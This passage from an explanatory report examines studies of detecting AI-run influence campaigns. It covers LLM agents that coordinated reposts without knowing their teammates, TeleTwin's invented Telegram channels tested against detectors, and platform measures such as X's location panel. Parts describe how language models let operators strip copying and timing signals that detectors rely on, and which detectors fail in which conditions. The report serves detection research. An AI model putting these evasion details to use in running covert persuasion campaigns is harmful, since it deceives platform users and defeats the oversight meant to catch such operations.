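The most useful result for an investigator is in the first column, where agents that didn't know they had teammates still reposted each other 82% of the time. Each had nine teammates among 49 other accounts, so choosing at random would have given about 18%. Only the campaign agents knew the hashtag at the start, and looking for posts that served their goal would have led them to each other. Coordination analysis could therefore detect a group that never agreed to cooperate.

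Orlando and colleagues emphasise a different result, that agents who knew their teammates coordinated almost as much as agents who planned together. They write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating. But in their appendix, they say the prompt that named the teammates also contained "explicit instructions for coordination", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the names from that of the instructions.

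The researchers also measured coordination but did not test whether a detector would have caught it. The ten agents were bound to resemble each other because they had the same model and task and nearly the same prompt. Their job was to spread the hashtag, and they might have behaved differently if they had also had to look unconnected.

### Invented campaigns among real Telegram channels

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel from March to August 2025. They then added campaigns of five, ten or 20 invented channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram.

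Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one. It published ten ordinary posts a day and, in most campaigns, four more that promoted a fictional claim, for example that a nonexistent relief group was diverting aid. The researchers generated 20 kinds of campaign, three times each.

Each detector's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

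| What the detector compares | AUC when the campaign fits the detector | AUC when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for reworded posts |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 for posts within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 for posts over six hours |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague claims |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 for four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 for one vague post a day |

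A fifth detector, for shared links, was perfect when the campaign used one and uninformative when it didn't.

Comparing meaning worked best. The detector used a program that places English and Russian sentences with similar meanings close together, and it found campaigns that used both languages as easily as those that used one. But its scores for quiet campaigns are less impressive than they look. An analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found, on average, one campaign channel when the channels reworded a claim and 0.3 when each restated it in its own voice.

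To catch eight of the ten channels in that second campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. If all 195 real channels were active, that is about 32 false alarms for eight correct ones. The detector flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics but none of the eight Israeli channels. The detector for similar wording, tested on a campaign during the June 2025 war, flagged five of those eight. The communities wrongly flagged can therefore depend on which detector is used and when it is used.

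Antonakaki and Ioannidis know the members of only the campaigns they invented. Some of the real channels may have been working together, particularly state-aligned ones that repeat each other's reports, so a few of the alarms counted as false could have been correct.

### How far a simulation can stand for a live network

TeleTwin's second test ran the campaigns in a simulated Telegram. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B wrote posts for 100 channels, each based on a real channel's earlier posts, while the researchers replayed real messages from 20 official and state media channels.

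Every detector failed in the simulation. The one that compares meaning had identified reworded campaigns perfectly among real channels, but its AUC fell to about 0.6. This was partly because the campaign channels published more ordinary posts, about 45 a day instead of ten, but more because the simulated channels were too much alike. A typical ordinary channel scored 6.1 on the detector's scale, compared with 0.14 in the real data.

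The timing of posts in the simulation was fairly realistic. Its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated with Telegram's at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But when war broke out between Israel and Iran, the number of such posts rose 2.2-fold in the simulation and 10.6-fold in reality. The simulation also failed to reproduce the variety among ordinary users that a detector needs to pick out a campaign.

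In the two simulations, Orlando and colleagues' campaign agents stood out clearly from the other agents, while TeleTwin's campaign channels blended in. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers built the accounts. In the first study, ordinary agents had different political backgrounds, while the campaign agents shared a task and a prompt. In the second, every campaign channel had its own borrowed voice and published mostly ordinary material. Neither result can be used as a detection rate for X or Facebook. TeleTwin's test among real channels is closer to live conditions, though its campaigns were invented and only two weeks old.

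Neither study included logins, devices or telephone numbers, and the simulated operators had no office, budget or deadline. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that a language model lets an operator remove the signs of copying and simultaneous posting at no cost, but real operators are often less careful than they could be. LKM Company, the French advertising agency, published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic also reports that LKM registered the domains for its news sites within ten weeks, and that most of the more than 250 X accounts commenting on the sites' articles were created in June and July 2025.

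Other operators do more to disguise their accounts. The control panel that a Turkish company built for about 1,000 fake accounts gave each account a period of ordinary-looking activity before its first use in a campaign. Anthropic found the operation through its own systems, so the case doesn't show whether X would have recognised the accounts.

In TeleTwin's simulation, the detector also flagged ordinary channels that had picked up the campaign's claims and restated them in their own posts. In each of two runs, these made up 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels flagged. On a real platform, they would be people the campaign had persuaded, and content alone would not distinguish them from the campaign's own accounts.

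### Recognising the writing

Text detection has the same problem with background. A program that counts short sequences of letters distinguished TeleTwin's simulated posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. For comparison, it distinguished real spring posts from real summer posts with an AUC of 0.66, since subjects change. But the program had been trained on output from the model it had to recognise, and the tests on tweets showed that accuracy can collapse without such training data or after fine-tuning.

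The 40-fold difference comes from an extreme case in which one model writes for nearly everyone. Platforms are not close to that, but as more people use models to write or tidy their posts, forty similar comments about a port will look less unusual.

### Where X accounts are based

The new platform measure with the most visible results relies on account details rather than wording. In November 2025, X introduced an "About this account" panel. According to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), it displays the country where an account is based, the date it joined and changes to its username. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, adds that readers can see how an account connects to X, such as through a particular country's app store. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, described the aim as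 "securing the integrity of the global town square".

Users began checking political accounts at once. Cheddar reports that NewsGuard found several popular accounts, supposedly run by Americans, that were based in Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa. Some had been among the main sources of misleading claims, such as the claim that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a presidential debate. *Feature on X reveals foreign origins of many US political-oriented accounts* (Demkivskyi, 2025) mentions a verified account from Eastern Europe that impersonated the former immigration official Tom Homan. Indicator also describes networks of accounts that posed as attractive young women and were run from overseas.

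The panel gives any reader location information that only the platform could see before, though it is less precise than a login record. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) raises doubts about its accuracy. The panel also gave people something new to fake. Within days, a claim spread that the US Department of Homeland Security's account was based in Israel. Bier called this misinformation, and the department replied that screenshots are easy to forge, according to Axios (2025). Readers can check such a screenshot by opening the panel, which was not possible with the fake error message from hisvault.eth.

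Human Rights Watch objects that the location panel endangers users, including people whom governments pursue across borders. It also makes dissidents abroad, whom some persona networks harass, reveal more about themselves. The Cipher Brief's *X's Location Feature Exposes a Real Problem, but Does Not Fix It* (2025) points out that the panel arrived while the US government was dismantling the agencies meant to deal with foreign influence. Readers can spot a suspicious location, but someone still has to establish who runs the account.

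A foreign location is not evidence that a language model wrote an account's posts. Indicator's reporter notes that people in countries such as Macedonia, India and Vietnam have targeted Americans with political posts for a decade, so the practice is older than ChatGPT. Many of the accounts exposed in November may have used a model, but the panel can't show which ones. The panel would also have helped little with the Kenyan user who ordered tweets in batches of 50, or with Comm&Sense in the Philippines, because both addressed audiences in their own countries.

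Reddit's human verification check addresses automation instead of location. Reddit applies it only to accounts already under suspicion, so it can't provide the first lead. It also tests whether a person is present without establishing who wrote the comment, so an employee who pastes Marge's comments from a chat window could pass it, as could the Zurich researchers.
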